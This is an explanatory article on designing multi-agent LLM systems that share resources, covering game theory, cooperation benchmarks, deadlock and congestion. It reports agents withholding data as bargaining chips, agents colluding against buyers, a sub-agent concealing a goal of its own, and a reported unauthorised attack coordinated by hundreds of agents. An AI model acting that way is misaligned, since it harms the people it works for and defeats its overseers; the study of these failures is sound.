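# Designing multi-agent LLM systems that negotiate and share resources when agents do not coordinate by default

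## Agents, shared resources and the meaning of coordination

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs) act side by side, each with some freedom to choose its next step. The models may split one job between them, or each may act for a different person or firm and have to negotiate with the others. They usually share something limited, such as computing time, money or a file that only one of them can safely edit at a time. Models often share these resources badly by default, so much of the design work goes into the rules and software around them.

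*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small incident of this kind. On 15 April 2026, the researchers started eleven copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write proof-of-concept scripts for security findings. All eleven sent requests under one API key, the credential a model provider uses to identify a customer and limit how much that customer can send per minute. Three lost their connections and stopped partway through, each wasting about 45,000 tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. The provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven one after another. The eight that finished had happened to space out their requests, and Agyemang and colleagues estimate that a five-second gap between agents would have prevented the three failures. Their estimate is plausible, but it is based on a single incident.

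*ToolSched* (2026), which deals with agents sharing one machine, points out that an agent running in its own container (an isolated software environment) has no sign by default that other agents exist. When a command fails because the machine is overloaded, the agent may try again, and the retries add to the load.

An LLM agent is a language model that takes actions through tools or messages to pursue a goal someone has set for it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers surround the model with memory, planning, tools and channels to other agents. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, which in the accident was the research team. Architecture means the rules and software around the models, not the models' training. On the day of the accident, nothing in the architecture rationed requests. The team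 fixed this by adding a proxy, a program that every request passes through on its way to the provider. The proxy introduced a protocol, which is a set of rules that fix who may send which message or take which action, and when. For Anthropic's models, the proxy by default lets five requests through at a time and makes the rest wait.

A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports or choices into an allocation, and often into payments. Yao and Zhang (2026) use the Kelly mechanism in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Each agent i bids an amount x_i for part of a fixed capacity C. If X is the sum of all bids, agent i receives (x_i / X) × C at a price of X / C per unit. For example, if the capacity is 100 requests a minute and three agents bid 2, 3 and 5 credits, they get 20, 30 and 50 requests. The price is 0.1 credits per request, so each agent pays exactly what it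 bid. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to judge whose work matters most. However, an agent that raises its bid reduces the other agents' shares, and how much that matters depends on whose agents they are.

### One owner or several

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol between agents of different owners, calls a session single-principal if every agent in it answers to the same principal. A session is multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have an agent in it and none has authority over the others' agents. The eleven coding agents belong to the first type. For the second, Qian and colleagues imagine two engineers, Alice and Bob, who work on one repository, a shared store of code. Alice's agent patches a bug in the login code while Bob's agent restructures the same files to remove duplication. The clash may show up as an error or, worse, the merged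 code may look plausible but be wrong.

A sole owner can settle any such clash by decree, so a designer working for one owner can simply assign shares. Alice and Bob need an agreement, a policy they accepted beforehand, or an arbiter. They also have less reason to trust what they see, since another principal's agent may serve different goals and may even gain by misreporting. If something goes wrong, each will want to check independently who did what. A designer working between owners therefore has to find rules that all of them would accept and that still work when one agent cheats.

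However, agents with the same owner can still have different goals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, define common interest strictly: the agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, like team-mates who win a prize together or not at all. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win have merely symmetrical goals. The eleven coding agents were arguably closer to this second case, since each had its own work to finish and took no account of the other ten. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares a supervising agent and its sub-agents to an employer and staff, and raises a more worrying possibility. The sub-agents have information that the supervisor lacks, which does no harm while they report truthfully but does if a model has picked up a goal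 of its own and conceals it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination problem

Game theory makes these differences precise. Suppose agents A and B share a request limit. Each can cooperate by keeping to its half, or defect by sending as many requests as it can, leaving fewer for the other. A payoff is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent's goal. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

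| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so defection is A's dominant strategy, the one that does better whatever the other agent does. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An agent that switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, because in each of the other three cells at least one agent would gain by switching. But moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off.

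This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. The argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, and each player needs to know only its own. The payoffs above come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which six recent models, including Gemini 3 models, defected throughout when nothing in the game discouraged it. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. A social dilemma is any situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

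When both agents belong to one principal who cares only about the total payoff, the outcomes are worth 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one defects and 2 if both defect. If A's goal is to maximize that total, cooperating raises it from 3 to 4 when B cooperates and from 2 to 3 when B defects. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, although the resource has not changed. A principal who controls both agents can achieve this by giving them the same goal, provided they actually pursue it, but someone who controls only one agent cannot.

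Agents that share a goal can still fail. Suppose the two agents must each send one large request in one of two time slots, and both requests fail if they arrive in the same slot.

| | B takes slot 1 | B takes slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes slot 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **A takes slot 2** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here the agents' interests agree completely, but A's best slot depends on B's, so neither agent has a dominant strategy and there are two equally good equilibria. This is a coordination problem because the agents gain by fitting their actions together but may fail to settle on the same plan. If each picks a slot at random, they collide half the time. Two copies of one model that respond identically to identical instructions would collide every time.

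Communication is enough to solve the problem of two agents choosing different slots. If one agent announces its slot, the other can take the free one. Hammond and colleagues note that in such cases the first agent has no incentive to lie and the second has no incentive to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, an announcement does not change the payoffs, so an agent promised cooperation still earns its highest payoff, 3, by defecting. A convention fixed in advance can replace communication if all the agents share it. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on opposite national rules for making way for emergency vehicles. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without that training. Because the experimenters deliberately trained the copies on conflicting rules, the result shows what incompatible conventions can do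 but gives little evidence of how often they will arise.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to align their behaviour. Conflict occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should not, as with competing sellers. Hammond and colleagues treat failures that stem from incompetence alone separately.

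Their definition of conflict covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. This is broader than the everyday meaning in one way and narrower in another. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection counts as conflict. Exploitation, with payoffs of 3 and 0, does not, because no other outcome helps the exploited agent without making the exploiter worse off. So a system can be free of conflict in this sense and still be grossly unfair to some of the principals.

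The same table can describe collusion if A and B are sellers and cooperation means keeping prices high. A market designer then wants to prevent the 2, 2 outcome, because buyers pay the higher prices and the table leaves them out. A device that stabilises cooperation among agents can stabilise a cartel just as well.

The kinds of failure call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of agents, argues that communication standards, shared conventions and error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion arise from agents' incentives and will persist regardless of safety training. The claim about conflict and collusion is too strong, because it assumes that a language model acts like a maximiser of fixed payoffs, which needs to be tested for each model. Hammond and colleagues more cautiously expect miscoordination to recede as models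 get better at communicating and reasoning about others, while greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. If they are right, it is reasonable to wait for better models to fix the coding agents' failures, but not the sellers'.

### Where a designer can intervene

Training changes the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on cooperative choices. The effect applies wherever the model is used, but few designers control training, and none controls the training of somebody else's agent. The prompt, the written instructions that a model receives with its task, is much easier to change, since an instruction such as "keep to half of the limit" takes only one line. Tewolde and colleagues object that both methods depend on goodwill, because some user or provider has to choose to make its own agent cooperative. In a social dilemma, that agent may be the one left with 0.

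A protocol changes what agents may send and when. Under the protocol that Qian and colleagues propose, the system rejects every message from an unregistered agent, and a stricter profile requires agents to announce changes before making them. A mechanism, such as the Kelly rule, changes the outcomes of the agents' choices. Tewolde and colleagues use "mechanism" more loosely, for changes to a game that let cooperation survive among selfish players, including repeating the game. The last point is the software that executes actions. A language model only produces output, so another program has to send the request, edit the file or transfer the money, and a designer can write that program to refuse an action.

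An architectural constraint, such as the token ceiling in HiveMind, holds whatever the model decides. HiveMind's proxy counts the tokens each agent uses, issues a warning at 85 per cent of the agent's allowance, and at 100 per cent saves the agent's state and stops it. Hooks in Claude Code are similar. Anthropic's guide describes them as commands that the program runs at fixed points "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". The guide also describes hooks in which a Claude model judges whether a condition holds, which leaves part of the decision to a model.

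A prompt does not meet the definition. A language model generates probable continuations of its input, and an instruction in that input shifts the probabilities, perhaps a long way, without ruling anything out. A good check is whether the rule would still hold if the model produced output aimed at breaking it. The weakness also appears in experiments. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the experimental companion to the paper of that name, reports that across six pairings of models in simulated markets, a written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement, while externally enforced penalties did.

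Those penalties left the agents free to propose what they liked, but attached consequences to their choices. Research on multi-agent systems distinguished such penalties from hard limits well before LLM agents existed. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) contrasts regimentation, which makes a bad action impossible and so reduces the agents' autonomy, with sanctioning, which only discourages it. With sanctioning, the software can at most guarantee the consequence, and only when somebody detects the breach. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) describe three robots that must not enter an occupied office, in a building where cameras cover only some of the corridors. Two robots break the rule in corridors without cameras, and a monitor that relies on direct observation penalises neither.

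A constraint also requires someone who can impose it. Agyemang and colleagues could route all their agents through one proxy because they owned them all. No one owns both Alice's agent and Bob's, but someone controls the repository, and a rule enforced there binds both agents.

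## What capable models do when nothing makes them coordinate

Capable models do not always coordinate when asked to, so a system may need rules as well as instructions. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models under very favourable conditions in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* The agents could share information without losing anything, and they were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. The best model achieved only 79 per cent of the possible output, and the worst 6 per cent.

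### When helping costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues divided 100 pieces of business data, such as sales figures for a region, among ten agents. Each agent always had two open tasks, each requiring four specific pieces. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit completed tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. Senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, and a public directory listed who held what. Each completed task earned the agent that submitted it $10,000 of imaginary revenue. Sending data therefore earned the sender nothing, but the agents were prompted to cooperate and given the system's total revenue as their goal.

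Agents lose nothing by helping each other, so this is not a social dilemma. It is hardly a coordination problem either, since one plan is plainly the best. An agent should request every missing piece from everyone who holds it, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as it has all four pieces. A simple program that followed this plan completed an average of 204 tasks in 20 rounds, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ceiling. A rough calculation gives 200, because an agent requests data in one round and submits the task in the next, so 10 agents with 2 tasks each can complete 20 tasks every two rounds. The program did slightly better because copies of the data spread, so agents increasingly already had what they needed.

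In each run, all ten agents used the same model. To find out where output was lost, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the requests, so the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The researchers also tried three changes a designer could easily make: spelling out the best plan in the prompt, paying a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, and hiding the agents' progress from one another. The table gives average output as a percentage of the ceiling.

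| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Plan in prompt | Sharing bonus | Progress hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
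| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

Gemini-2.5-Flash and o3 failed in nearly opposite ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash's output rose from 30 to 86 per cent when software made the requests, so its agents had mostly failed to ask for what they needed. Automating requests made little difference for o3, but automating replies raised its output from 17 to 95 per cent. The o3 agents were good at asking and submitting, and the loss came from their replies.

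Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information. They searched the "private thoughts" that each agent had to write alongside its actions for phrases about withholding or bargaining, such as o3's remark that one piece of data "will be a great bargaining chip". They found such phrases in 39 per cent of o3's entries and in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

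### Withholding or poor execution

The evidence of withholding is fairly good for o3 but weak for o3-mini. Output from o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software took over the requests, although its agents still answered 76.5 per cent of them. The agents also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, compared with 95 per cent in the baseline. Withholding cannot explain this part of the loss, because the agents already had everything they needed. The software repeated its requests every round, and the volume of messages may have made the agents lose track of their own tasks. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's private thoughts contained language about withholding, but these entries seem to come from different runs, which averaged 27 completed tasks instead of 103.

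Low response rates are also ambiguous, because an agent may request the same piece from several holders and need only one reply. With the plan in its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 57 per cent of requests but reached 82 per cent of the ceiling, the highest score any model achieved without automation. A late reply can also lower output for a while, just as a refusal does. The lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* on the website of ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, says many of the models "refused" to help, but these measurements do not establish that.

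Even o3's bargaining may be partly due to the prompt. Yadav and colleagues write that the environment had no financial framing, but the agents worked for a fictional company and saw a board listing every agent's earnings in dollars. The prompt also mentioned that agents could falsify the data they sent. Output from o3 rose only from 17 to 21 per cent in the version with hidden progress, but that version removed the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts and the public system messages along with the revenue board, so it does not settle whether the prompt encouraged bargaining.

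The plan in the prompt consisted of three short instructions: request what you need, send what others request and submit as soon as you can. These instructions doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and the bonus nearly tripled o3's. Yadav and colleagues infer that explicit instructions help models that execute badly, and that small payments help models that withhold. The results support this less clearly than they suggest. They class GPT-5-mini and o3-mini as withholding models, yet both gained more from the instructions than from the bonus, perhaps because the instructions cover replying as well as submitting. Only o3 gained more from the bonus. If all the agents have one owner, the instructions are the obvious thing to try first, but five of the eight models still fell short of 70 per cent of the ceiling with them.

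The data do not show that better models cooperate less, although the paper's title could suggest it. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of anonymous models. The correlation between these scores and output was r = 0.16, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. With only eight models, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment can rule out very little. The striking contrast between o3 and o3-mini comes from only one pair of models.

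The results held up reasonably well when the group size changed. With twenty agents the ceiling rose to about 400 tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 73 per cent of it. DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many tasks as before, so its share of the ceiling halved. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, in this experiment a clear shared goal and free communication were not enough to make several models then in wide use coordinate.

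### Reasoning models in public goods games

Sharing usually leaves a model with less for itself, so its choices also depend on how it weighs its own gain against the group's. Researchers often study this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common fund that grows and is then divided equally. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used groups of four in which each player started with 100 points and could contribute all or nothing. The fund doubled before it was divided, so a contribution of 100 points became 200 and returned 50 to each player. Contributing therefore left a player 50 points worse off whatever the others did, but if all four contributed, each ended with 200 points instead of the 100 they would have had if nobody contributed.

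Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot games, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Gemini-2.0-Flash contributed in all 100 games, but its reasoning version contributed in only 2. DeepSeek's ordinary model contributed in 23 games and its reasoning model in none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 games without extended reasoning and in 93 with it, so reasoning does not always reduce contributions this sharply.

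A second experiment removed the differences between models by using only GPT-4o. When Li and Shirado made it write out fifteen reasoning steps before deciding, its contributions fell from 96 to 33 per cent. The prompt stated no goal and described the preferable strategy as uncertain, but in one example GPT-4o introduced a selfish goal in its last step, which was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

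Groups that mixed the two OpenAI models show why this matters when agents have different owners. Over ten rounds, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents in its group because it profited from their contributions. But all-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups. Each principal would thus have a reason to choose o1, the model that makes the group poorer. GPT-4o also contributed less as the rounds went on when it was grouped with o1. In groups with two of each model, contributions fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50.

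Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to discipline one another. Seven agents played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. If agent i contributed c_i tokens and its group had N members, its payoff from the fund was

(20 − c_i) + 1.6 × (sum of contributions) / N.

In every round, each of the seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, for each token it contributed. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. The agents could not exchange messages, and the prompt again stated no goal.

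Llama-3.3-70B, a non-reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that humans gave in the experiment on which this one is based. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and gave five or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. Its average payoff was slightly below the 40 tokens per round that each agent would have earned if all had free-ridden, whereas full cooperation would have earned each 52. The option to punish did not get o1-mini agents to cooperate, since they chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time.

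The title overstates the case against reasoning, though. The reasoning model o3-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 7 per cent of decisions at its low setting and never at its medium setting. It mostly contributed about half of its tokens each round, which is mediocre cooperation but not free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from single runs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

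Results with newer models do not show a simple relationship between reasoning and cooperation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, including several prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at 56 per cent. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated just under 40 per cent of the time both with and without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. These differences are much smaller than those Li and Shirado found in older models.

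Affonso's ranking should be read with caution because the models were tested differently. The smaller models played both one another and programs with fixed strategies, but the most advanced models played only the programs, with one trial for each combination of game and program. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds after its partner had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. A model that mirrors its partner this closely will look cooperative or selfish depending on the partner. GPT-5 Nano, by contrast, cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated, so it would not score high with any partners.

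Two other papers from 2026 suggest that cooperation depends heavily on the situation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. *The Memory Curse* varied how many earlier rounds the prompt contained. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, cooperated 99 per cent of the time when the prompt contained one earlier round and 25 per cent when it contained 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated in both cases. A designer who tests a model against friendly partners for a few rounds may therefore learn little about how it will behave after a month of use.

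### Defection on instruction, coordination without it

These results leave open whether defection is a fault in the model. In the one-shot games where recent models defected, Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points. A model that played its dominant strategy was therefore following its instructions, and cooperating would have been an error. Tewolde and colleagues accept the premise, and note that the games are dilemmas only if the points capture all of an agent's preferences.

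Instructing a model to maximise its own points probably makes it less cooperative. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's public goods games, where it had no stated goal, but free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' version, which included the instruction. However, Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-4o reason before it answered, and Li and Shirado showed that reasoning alone can reduce its contributions. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in the one-shot games but cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's experiment, where the prompts contained only the rules, the history and a question. But Affonso's games usually lasted ten rounds, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate.

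Experiments of this kind cannot show that a model is selfish by disposition, so the objection is sound on that point. But defection remains a problem for designers, because agents that negotiate for different principals will normally be instructed to get the best result for their own side, and if they follow those instructions well, they will defect in a social dilemma. The objection does not apply to Yadav and colleagues' experiment, where every agent had the group's goal and several models still performed badly.

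Agents can also coordinate without being asked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had worked together the month before in an unauthorised attack. Unplanned coordination may not serve the designer's goal, so a designer has to decide which kinds of cooperation the architecture should enable and which it should block.

### Four causes of failure

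Agents may fail to coordinate because of their incentives, because they choose different plans that are equally good, because they execute a plan poorly, or because they have wrong beliefs about each other. These failures can look the same, but a fix for one cause may do nothing for another.

If agents behave differently once cooperation is in their own interest, incentives are the likely cause. The three models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* always cooperated in a game where cooperating was also the selfish choice, so they could recognise and make a cooperative move. They defected in the dilemma in response to its payoffs and their partners. Clearer wording will not remove a conflict between self-interest and cooperation, but payments, penalties or future dealings may.

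Larger rewards don't help when agents want the same outcome but pick different routes to it, as with the two agents that must choose different time slots. Doubling the payoff for success leaves both slots equally attractive. The agents need a message, a convention or an assigned order. Changing the model may not help much either, since the 25 models Affonso tested all scored between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination. But that score is only a rough guide, because it includes matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by not matching the other.

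If output jumps when software takes over a step, the model was executing that step poorly. This happened when Yadav and colleagues automated Gemini-2.5-Flash's requests. The designer can then leave the step automated, which is often cheaper than improving the model. This also works for agents with different owners if all the owners accept the software.

Agents with the same interests can still fail to coordinate if they doubt each other. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between a safe option and a joint project that succeeds only if both take part. Suppose the safe option always yields 3, the project gives each player 4 if both join, and a player who joins alone gets 0. If the other player joins with probability p, joining yields 4p on average, which exceeds 3 only when p is above 0.75. An agent that puts the chance at 60 per cent should therefore play safe, and if its partner reasons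 the same way, both miss the better outcome without either miscalculating. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly missed the better equilibrium in a stag hunt, though their result does not show whether the models doubted their partners or misjudged the game.

An agent can also fail to coordinate for several reasons at once. When Yadav and colleagues added a bonus for sharing, o3's output rose, which suggests that incentives mattered. But one o3 agent wrote that it would wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders always kept a copy. If the agent had misunderstood that rule, a sentence in the prompt explaining it might have raised output as much as the bonus did.

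## Rules for using a shared resource at the same time

Agents can block one another even when they share a goal and each acts sensibly. Suppose one coding agent has reserved file 1 and needs file 2 to finish its change, while another has reserved file 2 and needs file 1. If neither releases its file, both wait forever. This is a deadlock, in which each agent holds something another needs and none can proceed.

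### Deadlock and the order of acquisition

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the right-hand fork at the same moment, each waits for a fork that a neighbour holds, and they are deadlocked. *Dining Philosophers*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, requires a solution that also prevents livelock and starvation. In a livelock, the philosophers stay busy but none of them eats, for instance because they all keep picking up and putting down a fork at the same time. Starvation means that one philosopher never eats while others do.

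Deadlock cannot occur if every agent acquires resources in the same fixed order. Number all the resources and let agents take them only in ascending order, so that an agent never waits for a resource with a lower number than one it already holds. Now suppose that k agents were waiting in a circle. Agent 1 holds resource r_1 and waits for r_2, agent 2 holds r_2 and waits for r_3, and so on up to agent k, which holds r_k and waits for r_1. The rule would then require

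r_1 < r_2 < … < r_k < r_1,

which is impossible, because no number is smaller than itself. At a table with five numbered forks, four philosophers start with the fork on the same side. The fifth sits between fork 5 and fork 1, has to start with fork 1, and so reaches to the other side. That one difference breaks the circle.

Locking resources in numerical order works only if every agent follows the rule and knows in advance what it will need. A coding agent often finds halfway through a change that it must edit another file. If that file has a lower number than one it already holds, the agent has to release what it holds and start again. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from waiting indefinitely for a file, or free a file held by an agent that has stalled.

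### Language models as philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the philosophers. The prompt explained the problem and asked each model to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly, so the agents had a common goal. At each step a philosopher saw its own state and whether the two adjacent forks were free. It could grab either fork, release what it held, or wait. In simultaneous mode all five philosophers chose at once, and in sequential mode they chose one after another, each seeing the result of earlier choices. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in deadlock in the second version of the benchmark.

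| Player | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 0 |
| Random actions | 13 | 0 |

When the philosophers chose simultaneously, every model deadlocked more often than a program that picked actions at random, although the gap between GPT-5.2 and the random program could be due to chance. Copies of one model tend to reason and act alike. In a three-player game that deadlocked, two of the three GPT-5.2 agents gave the same reason: "I'll follow a consistent order and pick up my right fork first". The third reasoned much the same way. The agents used the right principle but misapplied it, because the proof that a consistent order prevents deadlock requires a single order over the forks themselves, and "right first" means a different fork for each philosopher.

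Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most. In every row below, the agents chose simultaneously, and meals are counted for the whole group.

| Condition | Deadlock (%) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, no messages | 90 | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87 | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0 | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 5 | 0.53 |
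| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 5 | 0.59 |
| Prompt to vary the timing | 0 | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an order of acquisition | 0 | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10 | 1.11 |

The ordering prompt instructed even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This prevents deadlock for the same reason as a global numbering, because the philosophers can each hold exactly one fork only if they all hold the one on the same side. With five philosophers, this prompt produced the most meals of any condition but distributed them less evenly than the other prompts. The timing prompt instructed philosophers to wait a turn or two now and then, which avoided deadlock but left many steps idle. Three rounds of messages worked as well but needed four to five times as many model calls. Showing the agents the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

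The first version of DPBench, from February 2026, was more negative about communication. When GPT-5.2 agents could send one message per step, their deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 per cent, and Hasan and BusiReddyGari wrote that communication did not resolve the problem. But each message reached the neighbours one step late, after its sender had acted, and senders did what they had announced only 29 to 44 per cent of the time. In the second version's multi-round test, the agents finished talking before anyone reached for a fork. The earlier result therefore shows only that late messages don't help.

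In the second version, Hasan and BusiReddyGari no longer attribute the failure to a lack of capability but to the protocol around the model, because the agents follow a deadlock-free rule if the prompt contains one. The results for Gemini support this, but the five models ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the same default protocol, so the choice of model matters too. The tests of prompts and message rounds used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 episodes per condition. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent, which would be far too high for a system that runs all day.

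The benchmark also counts an episode as a deadlock if it runs out of time without progress. This explains Claude Opus 4.5's odd result in sequential mode. Its agents chose to wait in about 36 per cent of their actions, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini. Most of its deadlocked episodes ended at the time limit without a circular wait, so a designer would need a different fix for them than for circular waits.

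Adding agents can make deadlock more likely. In a shared code repository, any two agents that each want the other's file can deadlock, and more agents means more such pairs. The result for ten philosophers doesn't carry over to this case because a circular wait at a round table has to include everyone, which becomes less likely as the table grows.

Giving identical agents different names is not enough to separate them either. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model had to collect eight balls in ten steps without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. When the model always gave its most probable answer, the copies completed no episodes, even with one labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower", because the labels did not determine who should take which ball. Success over the whole benchmark reached 99.6 per cent when the prompt asked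 each agent to divide the work based on the visible scene and take the part that matched its role, compared with 71.1 per cent when agents tried to predict each other. Prediction was successful in DPBench, but the prompt there also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once.

### Independent requests for a fixed capacity

Deadlock requires agents to hold one resource while they wait for another. Congestion needs only a single resource and too many requests at once. Suppose three agents share a service that can handle one request per round. They cannot communicate, and each sends a request with probability 1/3, so that average demand equals capacity. The possible outcomes are:

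| Requests in a round | Probability |
|---|---|
| None (idle) | (2/3)³ = 8/27, or 30% |
| One | 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27, or 44% |
| Two or three (overload) | 7/27, or 26% |

When three agents share a service that fails if more than one of them sends a request in the same round, random access wastes many rounds. If each agent independently sends a request with probability p, the chance that the service does useful work in a given round is 3p(1 − p)². This is highest at p = 1/3, where the service does useful work in 44 per cent of rounds. If the agents take turns, it does useful work in every round.

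The outcome gets worse if the agents think alike. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, from which the example comes, give the variance of total demand for N agents whose choices have a pairwise correlation of ρ:

N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With independent choices, ρ is 0 and the variance in the example is 2/3. If the three agents always choose alike, ρ is 1 and the variance triples to 2. All three then send a request in a third of the rounds and none does in the rest, so the service never does useful work. Under rotation, ρ is −1/2 and the variance is 0. A designer therefore wants each agent to hold back when another goes ahead, but agents with identical instructions and information have no basis for deciding which of them should hold back.

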